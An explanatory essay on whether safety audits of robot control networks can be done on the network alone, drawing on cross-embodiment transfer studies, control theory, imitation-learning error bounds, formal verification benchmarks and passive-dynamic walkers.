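# Auditing robots whose behaviour depends on body and environment as well as on the neural network

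## What is being audited, and where a robot's control can sit

Many robots now take their commands from a trained neural network instead of hand-written rules. This policy network turns sensor readings, and often a written instruction, into commands for the robot's joints. A safety audit checks, usually before sale or use, whether such a robot is likely to hurt people or break things. Auditors can examine the network by itself, much as they would a chatbot, or together with the machine it moves. The choice matters most when somebody copies a network from one robot to another.

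The Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team and the University of Macau tried this in simulation, in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026). Their network completed about 89% of its attempts at a set of two-handed tasks on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. The team then replaced ALOHA with arms from another maker, ARX, and kept the scenes, object positions and cameras the same. Success fell to 35.0%, although the weights were the same and the last stage of the system is designed to take the target arm's geometry as an input.

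If an auditor had passed the first robot as safe, that finding might not cover the second. A low success rate doesn't prove that a robot is dangerous, since an arm that stops short of a cup harms nobody. But the auditor measured how often the first robot drops or crushes things, and because the second arm moves differently, those rates may be too high or too low for it.

Real robots show the same problem. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's large robot networks rarely work on a new machine without retraining, even when the only change is a different gripper or a repositioned wrist camera. One public network did well on the robot its developers had tuned it for but scored zero on three unfamiliar arms. Zha and colleagues' own network averaged over 50% on those arms. Part of the problem is that the robot's own hand appears in its camera images, and *Cloak* (2026)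 found that an unfamiliar hand makes the network aim less accurately.

Other results are less severe. In simulation, *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) moved several networks from one seven-jointed arm to another and recorded success rates of roughly 58 to 74%. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reached 80.2% across five new arms with a network that uses only the geometry of the task, while general-purpose networks scored near zero. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success although the developers had collected no folding data on that robot. An auditor therefore has to find out how much a change of arm reduces performance, since the loss may be large or fairly small.

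### Once round the loop

A robot's control runs in a closed loop, which means that each action changes what the robot senses next. Sensors feed the policy network, the network sends commands to a low-level controller, the controller drives the motors, the motors move the body, the body acts on its surroundings, and the sensors pick up the result.

The choice and placement of sensors determine what information can reach the network. If the gripper blocks the wrist camera at the last moment, no amount of training will let the network see a finger behind the cup. Sensors also limit how often new information arrives, and ordinary cameras deliver around 30 images a second.

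The network determines the broader features of a movement, such as which object to reach for and from which side, but it is slow. Without special optimisation, a large network produces 3 to 5 actions a second, according to *RoboECC* (2026), while real-time control needs more than 30. Developers get round this by having the network output a short batch of future movements, called an action chunk, at each pass. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system in which most of the network runs in a data centre and a smaller decoder runs on the robot. About 250 milliseconds pass between a camera image and the resulting chunk, but the robot still receives 50 commands a second because each chunk holds several.

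A robot can receive fifty commands a second without a new decision behind each one. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that a reply from the cloud is based on the scene the camera captured, which may have changed by the time the arm acts. In 250 milliseconds, for example, a dropped cup falls about 30 centimetres.

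Even the choice of computer changes the control loop. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports tests of one network on one UR10e industrial arm with four computing set-ups. The network sent actions in chunks of 25. The arm performed each chunk at 20 actions a second, then stopped and waited for the next. It performs roughly S / (L + SΔt) actions a second, where S is the number of actions in a chunk, Δt is the time each action takes and L is the delay before a reply. The measured rate was 17.7 actions a second with a delay of 0.11 seconds, and 5.0 with a delay of 3.65 seconds. In every cycle the arm also moved for 1.25 seconds on old instructions, so a hand that entered the scene just after the camera took its picture could not affect the commands until the next chunk.

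The low-level controller is the fast software or electronics that turns the network's commands into motor currents or torques. On the UR3 arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), it runs at 125 cycles a second and the network at 25, so ordinary code divides each 40-millisecond step into five and determines the arm's path between network commands. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), similar code also calculates where in a late chunk the robot should start, and blends the old chunk into the new one. Limits on speed and force are commonly set at this level too and, like this code, are not part of the network's weights.

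The motors and the body also affect how a robot moves. Gears have slack, links bend, and a rubber foot deforms on a stone. These reactions begin at the instant of contact, long before the network could process a new camera image, and they can push a robot back towards balance or further away from it. Some researchers call this contribution morphological computation, though others dispute that it is computation.

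A robot's surroundings close its feedback loop and also determine what effect a movement has. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) gives the example of a kettle, whose tilt, flow and spout path are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

One safe behaviour can thus have its cause in several places. If an arm never injures the person working next to it, the cause may lie in the network's weights, which may steer the arm round people. It may also lie outside the weights. The low-level controller may cut the torque when the arm meets resistance, the arm may be too light and springy to do harm, or a fence may separate it from the person.

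### The networks, and how people test them

Most of the examples so far involve a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup in the basket") and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, each paired with an instruction. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a US nonprofit, describes one popular method for getting movements out of such a model. The model outputs text in small units called tokens, and the developer reassigns the least-used tokens in its vocabulary to movements. Other designs attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that generates the motion directly.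 Zha and colleagues' model works this way and runs at 25 cycles a second on a single graphics card.

A learned walking policy is usually a far smaller network with no language in it. It reads joint angles, the tilt of the trunk and a requested speed, and it outputs target positions for the leg joints, typically tens of times a second. Developers mostly train it by reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulated robot tries movements at random, and the training program strengthens whatever earns reward, such as keeping the requested speed without falling. The network therefore learns on a simulated body with a particular mass and particular motors. The two kinds of network are becoming less distinct. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that a single Google model now controls both a humanoid's walking and its hands, though its dexterity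 still lags.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network. Researchers look for patterns in the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce for a given input, that tend to appear when, for example, an object is fragile or a person is nearby. They may then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people may be able to name.

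Safety evaluation examines outputs and their consequences. Some evaluations are offline tests, in which the network processes recorded data and its outputs neither move anything nor affect which image comes next. The alternative is a rollout, one complete run of the policy in closed loop, on a real robot or in simulation. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* uses success in rollouts as its main measure and errors on recordings only as supporting evidence.

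### Two kinds of audit and three kinds of claim

A network-only audit uses the weights, the activations and offline tests, without rollouts or a model of the body. If one company's network goes into ten makes of robot, a single audit might serve all ten. The audit also needs no robot hardware, so nobody has to stand near a moving arm.

A whole-robot audit covers the network together with a stated body, low-level controller and range of surroundings. Simulated rollouts belong to this kind of audit because a simulator contains a model of the body, but the results are only as good as that model. Such audits are slow. Zha and colleagues needed over 1,300 trials on real robots to compare a handful of networks on ten tasks, and they were measuring success, which is much easier to observe than a rare injury. The audit also applies only to the stated setup, so a new gripper can put the robot outside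 its scope.

Either audit may make one of three claims:

- **Detection** is the claim to have found some faults. Example: the network's output is the same whether or not a child's hand is next to the mug.
- **Prediction** is a claim about what the robot will do. Example: this robot, carrying a full kettle, will stop before it touches a hand.
- **Assurance** is the claim that the robot is safe enough for a given use. Example: this robot may pour hot drinks in a care home.

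These call for different evidence. One clear case is enough to detect a fault. A fault of the kind in the example may well affect every robot that runs the same weights, so an auditor who had found it on ALOHA would have good reason to look for it on the ARX arms. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed a fault.

Prediction needs more, since whether the kettle stops in time depends on delays, braking and the weight of the water. Assurance needs predictions across the whole range of use, plus a decision about how much risk is acceptable. It also needs many trials. Zha and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per task, and even if all 20 succeeded, the result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of almost 14%, which is too high for a robot handling boiling water.

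### Robots in use in late 2026, and calls to audit them

Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, estimates that more than 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth. Shipments are only a rough guide to how many robots run learned policies, because the figures do not separate these from robots that play back fixed routines.

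Warehouses offer clearer cases. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. Physical Intelligence, which develops VLAs, has published a partner's account of a revenue-earning fleet that packs online orders across the United States and is growing towards hundreds of deployments. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

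The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) names the home as a possible first destination for humanoids, but they are not yet dependable there. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that humanoids from the company Figure completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. A version without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

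In some of these products, one firm supplies the network and another supplies the body. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) reports that Robot.com's wheeled humanoid, R-noid, runs on AI from Physical Intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot", and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest version on 10 November. The swap from ALOHA to ARX therefore raises a practical issue for anyone buying such a combination, who needs to know whose audit covers the assembled machine.

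*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes that a pool of human auditors watch a trained robot at work and divide its movements into short stretches of time. They mark each stretch with a tick if it is both safe and in line with human preferences, and with a cross otherwise. The robot's user receives a specification sheet listing the share of ticks for each task. In an illustration, one task scores 0.87 and another 0.52, which would warn the user against using the robot for the second. The auditors also take part in training, where they replace the reward the robot is learning from when they dislike a stretch of behaviour.

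This is a whole-robot audit, since the auditors judge the robot's movements and do not examine its neural network. Bharadhwaj did not consider it a practical framework, partly because nobody can watch a robot train for days on end. Another weakness is that the score is a share of ticks, so a spilled drink counts as much as a scalded hand, and a robot that scores 0.87 could be clumsy or dangerous.

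More recent appeals are broader. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* counts over $18.7 billion raised by companies that build AI for robots and puts dedicated funding for the safety of these models at close to zero. It was written by people who are raising money for this work, so they have a stake in the comparison. They want more research on interpreting, aligning and controlling robot networks, and they expect some methods to carry over from chatbots. Barez, who leads technical AI governance work at Oxford, would instead put the protection in layers that hold even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

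## What theory says about judging a controller without its body

Engineers were analysing controllers mathematically long before robots had neural networks. Their mathematics mostly concerns simple machines, but it settles part of what auditors can conclude from the network alone, because a method that gives wrong answers about a controller made of a single number can't be sound for controllers in general.

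### Two coupled systems

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, described an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to a rule, and coupling means that each system's rule takes input from the other:

dx/dt = A(x; S(y))

dy/dt = E(y; M(x))

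Here x is the state of the agent, which changes according to the rule A, and y is the state of the environment, which changes according to the rule E. The sensors, S, turn the state of the environment into input for the agent, and the motors, M, turn the state of the agent into effects on the environment. For an audit, it makes sense to let x be the state of the policy network, including any memory it has, and to let y cover the low-level controller, the body and the surroundings.

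An auditor who has the weights knows A, and can use it to calculate the network's response to any input the auditor supplies, as in an offline test. A alone doesn't determine which inputs will arrive once the robot is running, because these depend on y, and y depends on what the robot did a moment earlier. Calculating how the loop unfolds requires both rules. Beer therefore attributes behaviour to the pair, whose interaction is "in general jointly responsible" for it.

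Coupling can also create behaviour that neither half shows alone. Suppose dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. With y fixed, x changes at a constant rate, and the same is true of y with x fixed. When the two are coupled, both oscillate forever. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) describes a more complex case, a simulated agent whose artificial nervous system is a different kind of dynamical system in its body and environment than in isolation.

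In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer called the whole system of brain, body and environment the proper unit of analysis. The three need not be equally responsible for behaviour, though, and a network that ignores people is defective in any body. Beer also concedes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The two equations show what information a network-only audit lacks, but how much it matters depends on the actual rules of the system being audited.

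### One controller on several bodies

Take a robot that balances a pole, and let x be the pole's tilt in degrees. From one time step to the next the tilt changes as

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

where u is the command. The number a describes what the pole does without help: above 1 it falls further at each step, and below 1 it rights itself. The number b is how far one unit of command moves the pole, which depends on the motor and on the weight it has to shift. The controller pushes against the tilt in proportion, u = −k·x. Putting this into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t), so every step multiplies the tilt by a − bk. The pole settles only if that multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

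In this example, k is the entire controller and corresponds to the weights of a network. Each pole in the table starts at a tilt of 1 degree.

| Body | a | b | k | Multiplier | Tilt after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by itself, medium motor | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0001° |
| Falls by itself, strong motor | 1.2 | 3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 6.2° |
| Falls by itself, weak motor | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.5° |
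| Rights itself, controller off | 0.9 | any | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35° |
| Rights itself, strong motor | 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 58° |

With the strong motor, each push overshoots and the pole swings wider every time. With the weak motor, the pole tips over slowly, its tilt doubling in about 18 steps. A self-righting pole is safe without a controller, but it becomes unsafe when this controller drives it through a strong motor.

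Delay can also make a controller fail. If each command relies on a reading two steps old, the otherwise successful combination of a = 1.2 and b = 1 produces swings that grow by about 10% a step.

The example proves that examining k alone cannot show that the robot will stay upright, because a robot that balances and one that falls over can have the same k. But k is still informative. For a = 1.2, a gain of 0.8 works with any b between 0.25 and 2.75, so an auditor with only a rough idea of the motor's strength could reach a verdict. An auditor could detect some faults with even less knowledge. If a programmer had got the sign wrong and set k to −0.8, the multiplier would exceed 1 for every pole that falls by itself, whatever the motor's strength, as long as a positive command pushes in the positive direction.

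A real policy network may do more than apply a fixed gain. It could estimate b from the effect of its last few commands and adjust, which control engineers call adaptive control. It would then work on a wider range of bodies, but that range would still have limits, and an auditor would need a model of the bodies to find them.

### Small errors on recordings, large errors in motion

Auditors can't read a gain off a large network, but they can compare its outputs with a human demonstrator's actions on recordings kept out of training. The gap between the two is the held-out error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a network with a tiny held-out error may not do even roughly what the demonstrator did.

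Simchowitz and colleagues study a set-up in which an expert demonstrates a task of H steps several times. A training method then produces a policy from the recordings, without further contact with the expert or the robot and without access to the robot's equations of motion. Their analysis compares the policy's error on the expert's states, which can be estimated from held-out recordings, with its execution error, which is the extra cost when the policy runs the robot.

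The paper constructs a family of tasks in which a method can reduce the error on the expert's states to some small value ε. But for every method that produces what the paper calls a simple policy, the family contains a task on which the execution error is at least proportional to 1.05^H × ε, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200 steps. A network that sends 25 commands a second completes 200 steps in eight seconds. The figure 1.05 comes from the construction and isn't a measurement of any robot.

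The conditions are surprisingly mild. The expert is smooth and never acts at random. The robot is stable in the strong sense that the effect of any nudge fades exponentially, both when it receives no commands and when the expert controls it. A policy counts as simple if it uses only the current state, its average output varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its output is the same in every state.

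The proof uses two bodies, each with its own expert, that look identical in the demonstrations. Each body can move in two directions, but near its resting point the demonstrations cover only one, so the policy's response in the other, g, is a guess. For one choice of the construction's parameters, each step multiplies an error in the undemonstrated direction by 1.4 + g on one body and by −0.9 + g on the other. An error shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. The two multipliers always differ by 2.3, so no value of g keeps both bodies stable. The best compromise, g = −0.25, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. The small initial error comes from another part of the task, which is hard to copy exactly.

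Doing nothing in the undemonstrated direction doesn't help either. One of the bodies is stable by itself only because its two directions of movement counteract each other, and copying the expert cancels that effect. Each expert is perfect on its own body, where the multiplier is 0, but if the experts swap bodies, errors grow by a factor of 2.3 per step. As in the pole example, success on one machine doesn't guarantee success on another, and here that is true even of a flawless demonstrator.

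When the body is unstable without control, the factor rises to 2^H, so ten steps multiply the error by about 1,000, again up to a ceiling. This holds for every training method and every kind of policy, including policies with memory, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

Most ways around this problem require information about the body. If the developers know the equations of motion, they can restrict training to policies that keep this particular robot stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that once a policy and body are stable together, the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states. The constant depends on how quickly the pair recovers from a disturbance. A good score on recordings can therefore support a guarantee, but only once someone has established that stability.

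Better recordings also help. If the demonstrations spread out in every direction, for instance because random pushes knocked the robot off its path while the expert corrected it, the bound on execution error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. An auditor can check the recordings for this spread without using a robot, but the guarantee still assumes that the expert keeps the body stable.

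Many current robot networks also fall outside the class of simple policies. In simulations of the stable construction, ordinary imitation did badly, and it performed worse when executed as training went on, even though its validation error fell. Even random commands did better, because the body's own stability absorbed them. Diffusion policies, which generate each action by refining random noise, accumulated less error, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced it further. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunks to the body's stability while each chunk runs. Most VLAs output actions in chunks, so the 1.05 result doesn't apply to them directly.

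The result for unstable bodies covers learning from recordings alone, so it doesn't apply to most walking policies, which developers train by trial and error in simulation. Both results also concern worst cases. They establish that a low held-out error can't guarantee good behaviour, but not how often real robots with a low error behave badly, which takes trials to find out.

This may surprise auditors who are used to chatbots, because earlier work had shown that for text the error grows at most polynomially with length. That proof relies on the learner often choosing exactly the same word as the expert. It doesn't carry over to motor commands, which are continuous numbers that an imitator will almost never match exactly.

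### Proving limits on a network, and on a loop

Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once, whereas tests on recordings cover only the recorded inputs. The auditor states a condition, for example that the commanded speed stays below 0.2 metres a second for every sensor reading that shows something within half a metre. A program then proves that the condition holds for all of those readings, finds one that violates it, or runs out of time.

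Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems on which such programs now compete. The smallest network has about a hundred parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. Amazon's warehouse model has 62 billion parameters, about 450 times as many. The largest network in the benchmark for vision transformers, a type common in VLAs, has only 76,000 parameters because the benchmark's designers shrank the networks to make proofs easier.

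A proof about a network can also cover only a narrow range of conditions. In a benchmark meant for indoor robots, the task is to prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A proved limit on a network's output holds in any robot that uses the network, as long as the inputs stay within the set the proof covers. But it only limits the network's commands. If the network always commands a stop when a hand comes within half a metre, a light arm may stop in time while a heavy one coasts into the hand.

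Closed-loop reachability analysis checks the network together with a model of the body. The program starts with a region of possible states. It calculates all the commands the network could give in that region, then uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the robot could be in when the next command is due, and repeats. If none of the resulting regions touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the period analysed, assuming the equations are right. Since the exact regions have awkward shapes, the program encloses each one in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess carries over to the next step, and after many steps the region may be too large for the program to prove anything.

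One benchmark in the latest competition for these programs is a four-rotor drone. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its state with twelve numbers for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the commands every 0.1 seconds. The drone weighs 1.4 kilograms and may start up to 0.4 metres from its nominal starting point in any direction, with some initial velocity. The task is to prove that, over five seconds, the drone reaches an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stays there.

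A program called CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after splitting the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach couldn't prove it, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction.

That is close to the largest system in the competition. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of its controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs, though programs can verify far larger networks in isolation. A closed-loop proof is therefore feasible for a small network that flies a drone or balances a pole, but far from feasible for a VLA with cameras.

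A proof about a robot that steers by camera also needs a model of what the camera will see. Researchers studying an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera joined its controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position. The proof then covers positions instead of pixels, but its reliability depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

Another benchmark shows how much the result depends on the rest of the loop. Its controller has to swing a pendulum into a safe range within half a second. Three programs proved that it does so when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can only analyse a network that responds continuously. Under that assumption, with the same weights and the same pendulum, it found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late.

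A whole-robot audit can use the same software as an audit of the network alone. Some problems in the network competition include the equations of motion in the network file, so a program designed only for networks can prove that a simple robot remains safe. This counts as a whole-robot audit here because the equations describe the robot's body.

### Recovering the body from the network

A defender of network-only audits can reply that a good controller already contains the missing information. The internal model principle in control theory is a rigorous result of this kind. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, under suitable assumptions a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them.

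Suppose a steady draught adds 1 degree of tilt to the balancing pole at every step. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.8, the pole comes to rest at a tilt of 1.67 degrees instead of upright. To bring it upright, the controller needs a running total of past errors, which keeps producing a constant push after the error has gone. The controller then contains a constant signal that corresponds to the draught. On a rocking ship, the controller would need an oscillator at the frequency of the waves, and an auditor who found one could infer something about where the robot was meant to work.

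The principle concerns disturbances, but an audit also needs information about the body. The gain of 0.8 balances every pole with a = 1.2 and b between 0.25 and 2.75, yet it contains no copy of a or b.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an older and broader claim in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. But the observer imposes the model from outside, and the model may be trivial.

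*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reply. It considers an agent that accepts goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, and achieves each with a probability close to the best possible. It proves that the agent's policy alone determines an approximate model of its environment, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

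The method offers the agent a choice. In one example, a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions by either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The option it chooses is evidence of which is more likely to succeed. With enough well-chosen pairs of goals, these choices determine the probabilities. The method needs only the policy's answers to queries, not its activations or any rollouts, so it suits a network-only audit very well.

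The accuracy depends on how capable the agent is. If P is the true probability of some outcome, n the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its maximum shortfall from the best possible success rate, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with a shortfall of 10%, the recovered model estimates a true probability of 50% to within about 7 percentage points. For rare outcomes, the error can be larger relative to the probability itself. If an arm knocks over a cup once in a hundred attempts, the error can be as large as 1.5 points, so the recovered model may put the risk at zero. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned such rare events at all, and these are often the events a safety audit is meant to find.

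The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent must observe it fully and be able to get from any state to any other. In the accompanying experiment, which used an environment with 20 states and five actions, the method still worked when the agents failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full observation and extends the result to less general agents. The agent still needs some generality, since Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at reaching its goal in a single step.

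The harder problem for auditors is that the theorem assumes the agent succeeds. An agent succeeds by acting through a body, and measuring that success takes rollouts or a simulator. An auditor who relies on the theorem therefore also relies on the result of a whole-robot test.

The recovered model also describes the environment in which the agent was competent, including the body it had at the time. Copying the weights to another robot doesn't change the policy's outputs for the same queries, so the method recovers the same model. For the two-handed network that lost more than half its success rate between ALOHA and the ARX arms, the method would at best describe ALOHA.

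A network's model could change with the robot if the network has learned about many bodies or takes a description of the current one as input. But competence at many tasks doesn't imply that the model can change this way. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, and a new arm counts as a change of environment in their terms.

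Even so, a model of the old body could help an auditor. For instance, the auditor could use it to find how far the network's training robot moved for a given command, then measure how far the new arm moves for the same command. A large difference would be a warning before anyone ran a full trial.

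## Experiments that remove the network or change the body

The most direct way to find out what a body contributes to behaviour is to remove the network and see what the robot still does. The opposite experiment keeps the network and changes the body. Researchers have run both kinds, with real machines in the early experiments on walking and mostly in simulation since then.

### Walking without a controller

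*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine that walks down a gentle slope, driven only by gravity. It has stiff legs about half a metre long, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. A centre leg alternates with a pair of outer legs, much as a person moves on crutches, so the machine can't topple sideways. Small motors lift each foot as it swings so that it clears the ground, but no motor sets the timing or length of the steps.

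To explain why such a machine neither stops nor runs away, McGeer began with a wagon wheel that has spokes but no rim. On a slope, the wheel repeats the same cycle at every step:

1. The wheel pivots over the spoke on the ground, slowing down as the hub rises and speeding up as it falls.
2. The next spoke hits the ground, and the impact removes a fixed share of the wheel's speed.
3. The hub is now slightly lower than it was one step earlier, so gravity has added a fixed amount of energy.

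Let η be the share of speed that survives an impact, E the wheel's kinetic energy just before an impact, and G the energy that gravity adds per step. Then

E(next) = η²·E + G

The energy settles at G / (1 − η²), where the loss at each impact equals the gain. Any difference from that energy is multiplied by η² at every step. In an earlier report with the same title, McGeer (1988) worked out an example with half-metre spokes 34 degrees apart on a 2% slope. There η is 0.90 and the wheel rolls at 0.36 metres a second. Each step multiplies the difference by about 0.81, so about an eighth of it is left after ten steps.

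This factor plays the same role as the multiplier a − bk for the balancing pole, but has nothing corresponding to the controller's gain k. It depends only on the angle between the spokes and on how far the mass lies from the hub. The slope determines G, so the wheel rolls faster on a steeper slope and stops on level ground. The total mass makes no difference, because E and G are both proportional to it.

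A walker has only two legs, so the free leg has to swing forward in time for the next step. It swings from the hip like a pendulum. In an idealised version of the machine, each step takes about 65% of the leg's natural pendulum period. Doubling all the machine's lengths makes a step last about 1.4 times as long. On a steeper slope, the machine mainly takes longer steps, not quicker ones.

McGeer started the real machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a 2.5% slope it walked at 0.46 metres a second. McGeer also calculated how it recovers from small disturbances. An error in speed shrinks to 0.70 of its size with each step, and an error in the swing of the free leg disappears almost at once. A mismatch between step length and speed shrinks more slowly, to 0.83 of its size with each step, and it changes direction each time, so a step that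 is too long leads to one that is too short.

Bigger disturbances make the machine fall. It topples if somebody stands it upright and lets go, and many designs tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the leg on the ground. A typical design can withstand a push about a quarter as strong as the push that would knock it over with its legs locked.

Small changes to the body can also stop it walking. A little friction in the hip eliminates the steady gait, which is why McGeer used ball bearings. If the legs' weight is too close to the hip, they swing too slowly to catch the machine as it falls forward. If the weight is too low, each footfall wastes too much energy, though extra mass at the hip can correct this. The legs' front-to-back balance is especially delicate, and moving their centre of mass by a few millimetres very noticeably changed how it felt to start the machine.

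An auditor who had only this machine's controller would find a routine for lifting feet, but could not tell from it whether the machine can walk, how fast it goes or what would make it fall.

Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, built a two-legged toy with no control system, so an auditor of the neural network would have nothing to inspect. The toy falls over if it stands still but is stable while it walks. The simulations that loosely guided its design didn't predict this stability. McGeer similarly saw walks that lasted the length of three six-foot tables, although they were unstable according to the calculations. An auditor who relied on these models to assess the whole robot would have rejected machines that work, so a model of the body needs checking against real trials.

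Passive walkers are an extreme case, since they can only walk down certain slopes. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes later robots based on them that use small motors to walk on level ground. Two of these, from Cornell and Delft, sense only contact with the ground, and their controllers only switch motors on or off once per step. In Honda's humanoid Asimo, by contrast, software planned the path of each joint, and stiff, powerful motors made the joints follow it.

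An auditor could therefore learn far more from Asimo's software than from the Cornell robot's. Asimo's predictability required its motors to do an estimated 29 times as much mechanical work as the Cornell robot's for the same weight and distance. In general, a network-only audit will reveal more about a stiff arm that follows its commands closely than about a springy one.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a robotic hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips that uses one command, "close", for every object. The fingers adapt to the object's shape because the materials give way. An auditor who examined only the controller would learn that the hand closes, but not how hard it would squeeze a child's finger, which depends largely on the tendons.

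### Two wires and a lamp

An auditor who understands a controller completely may still not understand the robot's behaviour. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, which runs faster when the sensor receives more light.

If each wire goes to the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it.

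Suppose each unit of light adds 0.5 metres a second to a wheel's speed, and the wheels are 20 centimetres apart. The left sensor receives 1.2 units and the right sensor 1.0. One wheel runs at 0.6 metres a second and the other at 0.5, so the cart turns at about 29 degrees a second. It turns right if the wires are straight and left if they are crossed.

An auditor who saw only the controller would find two identical gains of 0.5. These determine how sharply the cart turns, but not whether it avoids a person carrying a lamp or drives into them. Swapping two plugs or mounting the sensors on the wrong sides would reverse the behaviour without changing either gain. The auditor would need only a wiring diagram that shows where the sensors are to predict which way the cart turns.

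### A body that sorts handwritten digits

In *Morphological Cognition*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) produced simulated robot bodies that can recognise pictures to a limited extent without a neural network. Each robot is a flat, soft structure of up to 14 by 14 squares. Some squares are passive, some act as muscles that expand and contract in a fixed rhythm, and some are sensors. Each sensor square corresponds to one pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit and swells or shrinks according to that pixel's brightness.

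The picture therefore changes the shape of the body, which changes how the muscles move it. Mertan and Cheney used an evolutionary program to find bodies that moved one way for a zero and the other way for a one. Over 30,000 generations, the program randomly altered existing designs and favoured those that did this well. It scored each successful design by the shorter of its two distances, so a robot couldn't score well by moving far for only one digit. In one resulting robot, the muscles form a limb that pulls the body left for a zero and pushes it right for a one. Another robot uses only six sensor squares.

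The robots evolved with a single picture of each digit. Mertan and Cheney discarded designs that exploited errors in the simulator, then chose ten of the remaining robots and tested them on 1,000 new pictures. They averaged 76.57% accuracy. Seven scored above 80%, but some did worse than guessing because a robot that barely moved counted as wrong.

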